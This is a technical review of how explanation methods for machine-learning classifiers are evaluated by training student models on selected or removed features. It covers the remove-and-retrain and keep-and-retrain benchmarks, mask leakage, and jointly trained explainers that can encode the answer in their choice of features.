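*RaKShA* (Raval, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) combined explanation methods with an LSTM that detects credit-card fraud. An unsigned summary on the website UPDF AI gives an accuracy of 99.8% with explanations and 85% without. These figures need caution, partly because accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. If one transaction in 500 were fraudulent, a model that never reported fraud would also be right 99.8% of the time. Explaining a model also doesn't change its predictions, so a gain of almost 15 points would have to come from dropping features or from some other difference in how the two models were built, and the summary does not separate their effects.

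Dembinsky and colleagues do not describe the remaining four studies individually, but the titles indicate how varied the group is:

- Cheng and colleagues (2020), *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*
- Hemamou and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Hierarchical Attention Neural Network*, on which behaviour by job candidates affects recruiters' decisions
- Li and colleagues (2022), *Face Synthesis with a Focus on Facial Attributes Translation Using Attention Mechanisms*
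- Khalane and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Significant Features in Context-Aware Multimodal Emotion Recognition with XAI Methods*

The review's entry gives no accuracies for them. The list is evidence that researchers in several fields have retrained models on selected features, but not that the features were good.

### A student that must reproduce the teacher's decision

Treviso and Martins treat explanation as communication between three parties. A classifier $C$ reads a text and makes a decision. An explainer $E$, which is their term for an explanation method, selects some of the words and passes them on as a message. A "layperson" $L$, the student, sees only the message and has to work out what the classifier decided. For $N$ test texts, the communication success rate (CSR) is

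$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(m_n)\,\big], \qquad m_n = E(x_n, C(x_n))$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they do not. The true label plays no part. If the classifier calls a hostile review positive, the layperson succeeds by also calling it positive.

The layperson in the main experiments is a linear model that receives the selected words without their order (a bag of words). Treviso and Martins chose a simple model because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. The classifier is a recurrent network with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight before the network combines them.

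One study compared three ways of choosing the words, along with a random choice. The gradient method ranks each word by multiplying its numerical representation by the classifier's sensitivity to that representation. The attention method takes the words with the largest weights. Erasure takes the word with the largest weight, blanks it out, runs the classifier again, and repeats this until the message is full.

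The table gives the CSR in percent for one classifier design. SST contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, AG News contains news articles, and Yelp contains business reviews. In SNLI, the classifier labels a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The layperson receives the full second sentence but only selected words from the first.

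| Words chosen by | SST (5 words) | IMDB (10) | AG News (10) | Yelp (10) | SNLI (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Gradient | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |

The random row is a baseline for the others. On AG News, a layperson given ten random words from an article already succeeds 92.38% of the time, so the gradient method's 96.49% is a gain of only about 4 points. On SNLI, a layperson who sees none of the first sentence succeeds about 74% of the time. The methods differ much more on the film and business reviews. On Yelp, attention beats random words by almost 23 points and the gradient method beats them by 12.

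Treviso and Martins suggest that the gradient method does worse because the words that produce the biggest local changes in the output aren't necessarily the most informative. Attention may have an advantage because it is part of the computation that produces the decision. Erasure also uses attention to choose each word, so it is not an independent check on this idea.

They also tested classifiers whose attention gives many words a weight of exactly zero, so the classifier determines the length of the message. One, which uses sparsemax, kept an average of 12.94 words per IMDB review and had a CSR of 93.24%. This is close to the 93.06% in the table, but Treviso and Martins warn against comparing CSRs across classifiers. An explainer can score higher without giving better explanations if its classifier's decisions are easier for a simple model to imitate.

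### Did the student learn about the teacher or the task?

Treviso and Martins also report that on IMDB, with words chosen by attention, the layperson gave the true label 89.46% of the time, compared with 91.79% for the classifier. Since IMDB has only two labels, these figures and the CSR are enough to work out how often the layperson repeated the classifier's mistakes.

The two models disagreed on 6.94% of reviews, and exactly one was right each time. The classifier's overall accuracy was 2.33 points higher, so the classifier alone must have been right on about 4.6% of reviews and the layperson alone on about 2.3%. The classifier was wrong on 8.21% of reviews. The layperson therefore made the same mistake on about 5.9% of all reviews, or 72% of the classifier's errors. The same calculation gives 64% for the gradient method and 54% for random words.

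The selected words seem to convey something about this particular classifier, because a student that had learned only the task would not be expected to copy the classifier's errors. But some of the shared errors could come from the reviews themselves. Both models may misclassify a sarcastic review, for example, because both associate its cheerful words with positive reviews. A useful control would be to train a bag-of-words model on the true labels, without any explanations, and count how many of the classifier's errors it repeats.

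On IMDB and SNLI, the success rate rose as the explainer sent more words, then fell when the message became too long. Treviso and Martins point out that a message containing the entire text carries no information about how the classifier behaves, even though it gives the layperson every word.

### Training the explainer and the student together

In the experiments so far, the explainer was fixed and only the layperson learned. Treviso and Martins also trained a new explainer together with the layperson, by minimising

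$$-\log p_L(\hat{y} \mid m) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the layperson, given the message $m$, assigns a high probability to the classifier's decision $\hat{y}$. In the second term, $h$ is the classifier's internal representation of the text and $\tilde{h}$ is the explainer's attempt to predict it. This term is meant to keep the explainer's choices connected to how the classifier processes the text. Its weight, $\lambda$, is set to 1.

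When the explainer and the layperson are trained together, they can develop a code that conveys the decision without explaining it. For example, an explainer with access to the decision could send "the" for every positive review and "of" for every negative one, and the layperson would soon learn to recover the decision every time. To discourage this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words from the messages. They also gradually reduced the explainer's access to the decision, until by the end of training it received the decision with a probability of 20%.

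Two human annotators also guessed the label from the selected words, shuffled into a word cloud, for 200 IMDB reviews and 200 SNLI pairs. The table shows the percentage of examples on which the student model and the annotators matched the classifier.

| Words chosen by | IMDB, machine | IMDB, people | SNLI, machine | SNLI, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 84.50 | 73.50 | 72.50 | 65.75 |
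| Attention | 93.00 | 89.25 | 76.50 | 72.00 |
| Jointly trained explainer | 98.50 | 96.75 | 93.50 | 58.00 |

On IMDB, joint training gave the best results for both machine and human readers, with messages that averaged only 2.7 words. On SNLI, it raised the machine's success rate by 17 points over attention but lowered people's by 14. Treviso and Martins conclude that this task needs more sophisticated explainers. The gap of more than 35 points between machine and human readers suggests that, despite the precautions, the two models had developed a code that people could only partly understand.

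The layperson's success rate tests the explainer's messages when the explainer is fixed, but after joint training it measures how well the pair achieved the goal they were trained for. Replacing the layperson with a new student would not necessarily reveal a code between the two, because the new student could also learn it from the training messages. The human readers were useful because they had not been trained on those messages.

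### When a student beats the full model

The studies with procedures clear enough to compare differ in what the student receives, what it must predict, and what input it gets at test time.

| Study | Selection | Student's target | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Global: half of the variables | True values | Selected variables |
| Schiller and colleagues | Instance-wise: relevant pixels | Emotion labels | Complete images |
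| Treviso and Martins | Instance-wise: a few words | Classifier's decisions | Selected words |

Guo and colleagues and Treviso and Martins both found that less input sometimes gave better results. Besides IMV-Tensor's gain on room temperature, RETAIN's error on solar output fell by about 10% with half the variables. In *The Explanation Game*, a bag-of-words model that read whole IMDB reviews was 88.96% accurate, while the layperson reached 89.46% with ten words chosen by attention. On Yelp, accuracy was 68.78% with the whole review and 70.18% with ten words. The layperson therefore closed 102% of the gap between random words and whole reviews on IMDB, and 109% on Yelp. These comparisons are inexact because the whole-review figures are a classifier's own accuracy, while the layperson's task was to match another model.

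With global selection, removing variables cannot add information about the target. Any real improvement must come from the training, usually because a model with fewer inputs has fewer chances to fit noise. Statisticians have long selected features to reduce overfitting, with no teacher model to explain. Selecting variables by RETAIN's scores improved its forecasts of solar output but increased its error on air pollution by 58%. The improvement on the solar data may be due more to how badly RETAIN handled the extra variables there than to the quality of its explanations.

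Instance-wise selection can also help because the classifier in *The Explanation Game* reads the whole review, in order, before any words are extracted. If a review contains the phrase "not a great film", a bag-of-words model given the full text may count "great" in the film's favour. A classifier that takes the context into account may give "great" little weight, in which case the word isn't passed to the student. The student therefore benefits from the classifier's use of context, and the selected words can also convey part of the classifier's prediction.

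Treviso and Martins draw a close parallel between explanation and feature selection. Traditional feature selection methods choose features once for a whole model, while explanation methods choose them for each input, but both fall into the same three families. "Filters" score the features and keep the best, as the gradient method does. "Wrappers" query a model repeatedly with different features, as erasure does. "Embedded" methods select features inside the model, as sparse attention does.

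Given this similarity, an ordinary feature selector is the natural baseline for an explanation method. Guo and colleagues' correlation ranking is one such selector, but it is among the simplest, and it suits linear relationships better than the nonlinear ones an LSTM can use.

Treviso and Martins used random words as their baseline. With little extra work, an evaluator could also test a feature selector for text by keeping the ten words in each review most strongly associated with either label in the training data and training the same layperson model on them.

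## Is it better to keep the selected features or to remove them?

The student test keeps the features an explanation selects. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the better-known benchmark, hides them and trains a model on the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls keeping the "dual" of removal, but the two tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders, partly because they measure different things.

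### Two questions and two copies of one column

Cai and colleagues describe removing the selected features as a test of whether an explanation method finds all the features relevant to the task. If it misses some, the student can learn from them and its accuracy stays high. Keeping only the selected features tests whether they are useful. Cai and colleagues make the stronger claim that this tests whether the method identifies features that influence the original model's decisions, but a student trained from scratch can only show that the features help with the task.

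Suppose the bank's data contain each applicant's income twice, in euros (column A) and in cents (column B), along with a column C of pure noise. The bank's model uses only A. A model with either income column is 90% accurate, and a model with neither is 60% accurate. The table shows the results for three explanations that each name one column.

| Column named | Accuracy after removing it | Accuracy after keeping only it |
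|---|---|---|
| A, which the model uses | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, the copy it ignores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C, noise | 0.90 | 0.60 |

When the evaluator removes A, the new model learns the same rule from B, so the correct explanation scores no better in the removal test than one that selects noise. In the keeping test, the correct explanation gets the top score and the noise explanation fails, but an explanation that selects B also gets the top score.

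Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until every copy of a feature is gone, so they removed features in stages and looked for a sudden drop. In the example, accuracy drops once both A and B are gone. But a correct explanation gives both B and C a score of zero, so C may be removed before B, which would delay the drop. An explanation that wrongly gives A and B equal credit is certain to produce the drop as early as possible.

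Hooker and colleagues also propose a remedy for models that explicitly discard features, such as a linear model with some weights set to exactly zero. The evaluator hides the discarded features before any retraining, so B can never replace A. Hooker and colleagues consider deep networks safe from this problem because every feature can contribute to the prediction. Cai and colleagues are less confident, because training doesn't guarantee that a model will use all the relevant features, or use them in proportion to their value. Useful information can therefore remain even after the correct features are removed.

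Duplicates can also cause a problem when the evaluator keeps the selected features. Suppose another model averages A and B and gives a smaller weight to column D, which holds separate information. A correct explanation ranks A and B above D. If the evaluator keeps the top two columns, the student gets the same information twice and does worse than it would with A and D. The score is lower than it could be, but it still shows that the selected columns are useful.

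### The benchmark in which popular methods lost to random pixels

Hooker and colleagues ran the removal test on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image and trained new ResNet-50 networks on the modified images. The three basic methods they tested were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which traces the gradient back through the network and discards negative values. With 90% of the pixels replaced, the new networks were more accurate on every dataset when any of these three methods had chosen the pixels than when the pixels had been chosen at random.

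Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the estimates, and VarGrad takes their variance. The supplement also contains results for keeping the selected features. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of each image hidden. A network given all the pixels reached 76.68%. A good method should score low in the first column and high in the second.

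| Pixels ranked by | Top 90% removed | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad (of the gradient) | 10.41 | 53.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of the gradient) | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |

The two tests put these seven rankings in exactly opposite order. The three basic methods do worse than random pixels in the removal test and better in the keeping test. VarGrad does best in the removal test by a wide margin, but in the keeping test its top-ranked pixels are worse for a student than random ones. Not every method shows this reversal. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Integrated Gradients did better than random pixels in both tests, with 29.41% and 67.55%.

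Hooker and colleagues, by contrast, called keeping "a poor discriminator between estimators" because accuracies varied much less than in the removal test. They concluded that it is easier to find pixels worth preserving than pixels whose removal does the most damage.

### How negative scores survive removal

In November 2025, Cai and colleagues argued that the removal test was at fault. Their main argument, which they call the sign issue, concerns features with negative scores.

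The removal test removes the pixels with the highest scores first and those with negative scores last. Once 90% of the pixels are gone, only the lowest-scoring 10% remain. A negative score often means that a feature is evidence for another class, and such a feature can become useful to the new model.

Cai and colleagues give examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the negatively scored pixels of a 7 form a 1. To see how this helps the new model, suppose there are 100 images of each of the ten digits, and a certain vertical stroke appears in all the 1s, in 40 of the 7s and in no other image.

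1. In the original data, 40 of the 140 images with the stroke are 7s, or 29%.
2. The teacher treats the stroke as evidence for a 1. The stroke therefore gets a positive score when the teacher predicts a 1 and a negative score when it predicts a 7.
3. The removal test deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s.
4. Every remaining image with the stroke is now a 7, so the new model can identify those 40 images with certainty.

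The mutual information between the stroke and whether the image is a 7 rises from 0.03 to 0.15 bits. Cai and colleagues use an approximation to derive such an increase for features shared by two classes. They assume that removal deletes the feature from every image of one class and from none of the other. Real explanations are less consistent, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

An earlier experiment by Hooker and colleagues supports this account. They squared the scores of the three basic methods, which ranks the features by magnitude, and repeated the removal test. The squared versions did slightly better than random pixels, whereas the originals had done worse. For Guided Backprop, squaring improved the result by 8.43 points with 90% of the pixels removed. Since squaring changes only the order of the features, negative scores must have caused part of the poor result.

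### Results on three image datasets

Cai and colleagues ran both tests on MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10, using a different network for each dataset and averaging the results over five training runs. The table shows the percent accuracy for Integrated Gradients and how much of the accuracy gap between random pixels and the full image each selection closes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
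| All pixels | 99.04 | 94.43 | 80.91 |
| Random 10% | 78.62 | 63.34 | 60.19 |
| Top 10% kept | 98.99 | 83.86 | 71.99 |
| Share of gap closed | 99.8% | 66% | 57% |
| Top 90% removed | 97.02 | 79.54 | 60.66 |
| Share of gap closed | 90% | 52% | 2% |

On MNIST, a student given the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did almost as well as one given the whole image. But the lowest-ranked tenth also closed 90% of the gap, so the method looks excellent when tested on the top pixels and terrible when tested on the bottom ones. Both results are possible because a digit's strokes contain more than enough information to identify it, and both selections can include parts of the strokes.

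The plain gradient and SmoothGrad show the same contrast. In the removal test, the plain gradient left accuracies of 88.93%, 74.05% and 62.16%, and SmoothGrad left 89.30%, 84.16% and 65.85%, all worse than the results for random pixels. In the keeping test, both methods had higher average accuracies than random pixels on every dataset, although the plain gradient's lead on STL10 was only 0.23 points.

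Mask leakage is another possible explanation for these high accuracies.

### Was keeping really a poor discriminator?

Cai and colleagues reply that Hooker and colleagues mixed signed and unsigned scores. In the removal test, the sign of the scores affects the basic methods but not SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, and this difference widens the range of results.

The original figures support this reply. On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels hidden, the three basic methods span 3.6 points in the removal test and 3.4 points in the keeping test. On Birdsnap, the ranges are 4.2 and 5.1 points, and on Food 101 they are 5.2 and 5.0. Keeping therefore separates the results of methods with signed scores about as well as removal does. A wide range also doesn't prove that a test is good, since a biased test can produce one too.

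But most of the difference must come from something about the combined estimates other than the sign issue. Squaring the basic methods' scores made them only slightly better than random pixels, while SmoothGrad-Squared lowered accuracy to 11.09%.

One candidate is the shape of the area they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. In the 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo tested how much this matters, using two rankings that ignore the teacher. On a set of bird photographs, a network retrained without a random half of the pixels was 70.99% accurate, but accuracy fell to 28.15% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Removing one solid block destroys more information because the missing pixels can no longer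 be inferred from their neighbours.

Song, Cha and Seo then blurred the outputs of several attribution methods before running the removal test. Blurring uses no information from the model or the image, so it cannot make an explanation more informative about the model. Yet one type of blur improved the average removal score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They used mostly squared attribution scores, so negative values cannot explain the improvement. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly reported that smoothing one method's scores brought its removal result level with those of two methods that naturally produce smooth maps.

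An explanation method whose output contains no information about the model can get a higher removal score than a correct one. In an example with two features, the label equals feature 1, and feature 2 is an unrelated coin flip. One method correctly reports which feature each model relies on, so for some models it names feature 2. Another method names feature 1 for every model. The second method gets a perfect removal score because it always removes the feature that determines the label.

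The shape of the selection may have the opposite effect in the keeping test, where scattered pixels can preserve more of a scene than a compact patch. This would fit the weak keeping results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on ImageNet. If so, neither test alone fairly compares methods that select compact areas with methods that select scattered pixels.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Cai and colleagues propose two versions of the keeping test that take less computation. In keep-and-fine-tune, the evaluator starts from the teacher's weights instead of random ones and continues training on a fraction of the reduced data. The more restricted version keeps the teacher's earlier layers fixed and trains only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores.

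They claim that the head-only version is 100 times as fast as full retraining because it uses 10% of the data for 10% of the epochs (passes through the training data). In their own small experiments, the reduction in work depends on how long the original training took. Head-only training lasted 10 epochs, compared with 30 for the MNIST network, 80 for CIFAR10 and 300 for STL10. With a tenth of the data, the number of training images processed falls by factors of 30, 80 and 300. These factors exclude the computation needed to produce the explanations, which also falls because fewer training images need one.

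Training only the head takes less compute than full retraining, but it measures something different. With the top 10% of pixels by Integrated Gradients, accuracy after head-only training was 96.47% on MNIST, 31.57% on CIFAR10 and 36.26% on STL10. Random pixels gave 32.87%, 19.12% and 15.30%. Full retraining on CIFAR10 reached 83.86% with the same selection, so the pixels contained far more information than the head could recover. The earlier layers have never been trained on mostly blank images, so part of the distribution shift returns. The advantage is that the result depends more on the teacher's own processing, since the student cannot learn an entirely new way to process the pixels.

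Integrated Gradients ranked first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient last on all three small datasets under full retraining, fine-tuning and head-only training, though some of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. An evaluator who needs only a ranking might accept the test that takes less compute, but its accuracy is a poor estimate of how informative the selected features are.

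Other researchers have tried to avoid training on masks made by the explanation method. *F-Fidelity* proposes fine-tuning that does not depend on the explanations, because a model retrained on the method's own masks could learn from information that leaks through them. Rong and colleagues skip retraining and replace hidden pixels with values estimated from their neighbours plus some noise. They report using up to 99% less computation and getting more consistent rankings between the two orders of removal. But Song, Cha and Seo found that blurring the scores improved results in most comparisons under this procedure too.

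### Does agreement with theory validate the test?

Cai and colleagues chose the three methods for their small experiments because theory suggested how the methods should rank. They expected Integrated Gradients to come first because it uses a baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient because averaging reduces noise. The keeping test produced this order on every dataset and the removal test did not, which they count as evidence for keeping the selected features.

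This part of the argument is close to circular, because researchers run such benchmarks to find out whether methods with attractive theoretical properties work in practice. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of conflict. Integrated Gradients satisfied its formal axioms but did poorly in the paper's removal test, and the paper cited this as a reason why benchmarks are needed in addition to theory.

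The expected ranking may also have a simpler cause. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. If the evaluator fills hidden pixels with the same baseline value, hiding that pixel changes nothing. Integrated Gradients therefore tends to keep pixels that would look different if hidden, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad can select some blank background. This could be a large advantage on MNIST, where the digits occupy a small part of a uniform background. The published tables have only random pixels as a control. A second control that kept the pixels furthest from the baseline would show how much of the result depends on having a teacher.

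The argument is harder to sustain in the larger experiments. Cai and colleagues applied head-only training to the ImageNet networks ResNet50 and SwinT, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches. The table shows accuracy in percent with the top 10% of pixels kept.

| Pixels ranked by | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.98 | 8.01 |
| Plain gradient | 13.06 | 7.35 |
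| SmoothGrad | 18.08 | 27.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.74 | 9.92 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 35.61 | 42.92 |

On SwinT, Integrated Gradients was less than 2 points better than random pixels and far behind SmoothGrad, contrary to the expected order. It did somewhat better when half the pixels were kept, with 52.03% against 45.39% for random pixels. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a failure of Integrated Gradients. They suggest that much of the path between the baseline and the image may lie where the network's output hardly changes, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel out. For example, for the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

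Adding noise moves the path off the straight line, and the smoothed version does much better on SwinT, as expected under this account. But SmoothGrad also beats the plain gradient by 20 points there, so averaging over noise may help on this network for some other reason. Cai and colleagues also show images in which Integrated Gradients highlights uninformative regions. This is weak support, because they argue elsewhere that people know too little about a model's internals to judge its explanations.

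The researchers also interpret changes in ranking inconsistently. Integrated Gradients came first on STL10 and last on MNIST in the removal test, and they concluded that the test was unreliable. But when its performance collapsed between ResNet50 and SwinT in the keeping test, they blamed Integrated Gradients itself. Either interpretation could be right in both cases. An experiment on teachers whose relevant features are known in advance would give better evidence.

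The case for keeping the selected features rests only partly on the expected ranking. The duplicate-column example and the squaring experiment don't assume which method is best. But the takeaway on Cai and colleagues' March 2026 slides, that "most explainers are reliable", is stronger than the results support. On SwinT, three of the six methods they tested were within 2 points of random pixels when 90% of the image was hidden.

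### Using both tests

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still relies on removal. It reports that a network retrained on CIFAR10 without the half of the pixels that its new method ranked highest was only about 30% accurate. The paper takes this steep fall as evidence that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions. Accuracy could also fall this steeply because the method selects more compact regions or gives negative scores to fewer informative pixels. Repeating the test with squared scores, and with the competing methods' scores blurred, would help separate these explanations.

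*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies removal to tables of income and credit-card default data. It uses global selection and replaces the values in the top columns with each column's average. Because the same columns are missing from every row, the pattern of removal cannot reveal any row's label. Duplicate columns are still a problem. Adding the keeping test would usually take little time, since the tables are small and models can be trained on them quickly.

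Cai and colleagues suggest a check that combines both tests. If an evaluator hides the same share of the features each time, a student trained on the highest-ranked features should be more accurate than one trained on the lowest-ranked. Integrated Gradients passes on all three small datasets. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad fail on CIFAR10 and STL10, where their lowest-ranked pixels gave slightly higher average accuracies than their highest-ranked ones. The evaluator doesn't need to assume beforehand which method is best.

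A large difference between the two accuracies can still be misleading. SmoothGrad-Squared passes on ImageNet by 52 points, but nearly all of that difference comes from removing its top pixels, and a student trained on those pixels did no better than one trained on random pixels. The evaluator therefore needs to compare each accuracy with the result for random features. Keeping the selected features directly tests whether a short list is enough to predict the target. Removing them is more useful for finding out whether the list has left anything out, provided that the evaluator ranks features by magnitude and does not blame the explanation for omitting information that the teacher never used.

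## Can the choice of features itself give away the answer?

Suppose a teacher model takes three columns as input. Column A equals the label, which is a fair coin flip, and columns B and C hold random digits from 1 to 9. The teacher outputs A, so it is always right. An explanation method keeps only B when the teacher predicts 1 and only C when it predicts 0. The evaluator then replaces the other two columns with zeros.

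| Label | A | B | C | Student's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0, 7, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0, 0, 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

The student reaches 100% accuracy just by checking which position holds a nonzero number, even though the number itself is useless. Every explanation here is wrong because none includes A, the only column the teacher uses, yet the method gets the best possible score for retained performance.

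This is mask leakage in its purest form. If $M$ is the mask and $X_M$ the values of the kept features, the student's information about the label $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Y; M, X_M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X_M \mid M)$$

The first part is the information the mask alone gives about the label, and the second is the information the values add once the mask is known. In the example, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0 bits.

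A mask can usually carry more than enough information for such a code. There are ten ways to keep two of the five columns in the bank's table, so the mask could carry up to 3.3 bits, while the uncertainty about default is 0.97 bits.

Global selection avoids this leak because the mask is the same for every row, which makes $I(Y; M)$ zero. In the three-column example, a student given only B or only C for every row stays at 50%.

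The code also works only with retraining. The teacher in the example never learned to interpret the position of a nonzero digit, so it could not use the code if the evaluator gave it the reduced input. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, tested a similar code on film reviews. Their "trivial" explanation marks the first tenth of the words if the teacher's prediction is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. It scored 0.29 on Sufficiency and 0.04 on Comprehensiveness, the same as random words. Both metrics hide words from the teacher without retraining it. A student trained on the marked words could easily learn the code. They note that remove-and-retrain has the same weakness, since a dishonest teacher could use a different preset order of pixels for each class.

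### How much do real explanations leak?

A correct explanation can leak the answer too. Rong and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable explanation marks the object's pixels, and their position gives away the class. In the keeping test, this leak raises the score. In the removal test, the hole in the image still shows the new model where the object was, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores poorly.

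Rong and colleagues tested how much ordinary explanations leak about the class by training a network to classify CIFAR10 photographs from masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks came from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each in its basic form and in three versions that combine noisy estimates. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

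Keeping the top pixels and removing them produce the same mask with its ones and zeros swapped, so the leak affects both tests equally. The leak could partly explain why MNIST accuracy stays high in both.

The leak matters only if the student can recover the mask from its input. Rong and colleagues write the information in the filled-in input $X'$ as

$$I(Y; X') = I(Y; X' \mid M) + I(Y; M) - I(Y; M \mid X')$$

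The last term is the information the mask adds about the label once the filled-in input is known. If the whole mask can be recovered from the input, this term is zero and all of the mask's information about the label counts. To test how close real inputs come to this case, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to classify each pixel as original or filled in. The network made almost no errors when the filling was a constant.

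They conclude that the pixel values "do not play an important role in the evaluation". This is reasonable if it means that the student does not need the values, but the values may still be informative. Suppose the method in the first example kept A and B for a prediction of 1, and A and C for a prediction of 0. The mask alone would determine the label, so $I(Y; X_M \mid M)$ would be zero, even though the value of A alone would also determine it. Comparing a student trained on the masks with one trained on the full reduced input can therefore show how much the values add to the mask, but not how much they would convey without it.

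### Making the filled-in pixels harder to spot

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill the gaps so that the student cannot easily find them. Adjacent pixels in a photograph tend to be similar (their correlation on CIFAR10 is 0.89), so each hidden pixel can be estimated from the eight around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

The first sum covers the four pixels that share an edge with the hidden one, and the second covers the four that touch it at a corner. Each hidden pixel contributes one equation, and a computer solves all the equations together because hidden pixels are often next to each other. Adding a little random noise then keeps the student from detecting filled-in pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

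This filling, called Noisy Linear Imputation, changed the results considerably. With a constant fill, networks retrained without the top 10% of pixels, as ranked by the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, were 74.94% accurate. Removing 50% gave 74.95%, so removing more pixels did not seem to lower accuracy. With the new filling, the two accuracies were 69.72% and 67.52%. When networks kept only the top 10%, accuracy fell from 76.86% with the constant fill to 72.83% with the new one.

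Rong and colleagues also measured how well different tests agree in ranking the eight explanation methods. The table gives the Spearman correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing and keeping, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing and keeping, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
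| With and without retraining, removing | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, keeping | 0.09 | 0.94 |

They suggest that leakage through the mask causes much of the conflict between the removal and keeping tests. They also argue that better filling makes retraining unnecessary, since retraining then barely changes the ranking.

The evidence for the first claim is indirect, because besides concealing the mask, the new filling makes the altered images look more natural, which reduces the distribution shift, and restores some of the hidden content when the missing pixels are scattered. Either effect could bring the rankings closer together. The result was also weaker on Food 101, where agreement between removing and keeping improved with retraining but fell slightly without it. Rong and colleagues note that many of the curves on that dataset are very close, which makes the rankings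 less stable.

In general, no filling can remove the leak entirely. If the kept pixels and the mask both depend on the class, each provides some information about the other. Rong and colleagues also tried using a generative network to fill the gaps with realistic content. Its fillings were even harder to detect, but it added details that were not in the original photograph, such as new markings on a dog. The problem is more basic for tables and text, because a column of income figures has no neighbouring pixels from which to estimate it.

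### Selectors that learn a code

Some explanation methods make leakage more likely because of how they are trained. Rather than work out each explanation from scratch, they train a "selector" network to choose the features for any new instance, as *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes. L2X (short for "learning to explain"), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a selector $e$ together with a predictor $q$ that receives only the selected features. Its objective is essentially

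$$\max_{e,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_M)\big], \qquad M = e(X)$$

where $Y$ is the output to be explained. Apart from a constant, this is the lower bound on mutual information that a student's log loss provides. L2X in effect uses the student test as a training objective.

In the three-column example, a selector that always keeps A and one that signals the answer with B and C both reach the best possible value of this objective, so the objective does not favor the correct explanation. The selector can signal the answer because it reads the whole input before choosing features. The jointly trained explainer and layperson in *The Explanation Game* could also have signaled answers this way.

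Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that methods which train the two networks together encode predictions in their choice of features. These methods also leave out "control flow" features, which determine which other features matter.

The control-flow problem also appears in a second small example, where columns S, P and Q are independent coin flips. The label equals P when S is 0 and Q when S is 1. A selector that can keep only one column keeps P in the first case and Q in the second. The student copies the value it receives and is always right, yet the explanation never includes S, which the teacher needs for every prediction.

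The split into mask and value information does not expose this. The mask depends only on S, which is unrelated to the label, so $I(Y; M)$ is zero and the split attributes the full bit to the values. But someone who knew only the value of P, and not why the selector chose it, would predict the label correctly just 75% of the time, because they would lack the value of S, which the choice of column reveals.

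### An evaluator trained on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to stop the predictor from learning the selector's habits. Applied to evaluation, it works as follows.

1. For each training example, pick a random set of features without looking at their values or the label.
2. Train one model to predict the label from whichever features are visible.
3. Stop training, and give this model the features that the explanation method selects on the test set.

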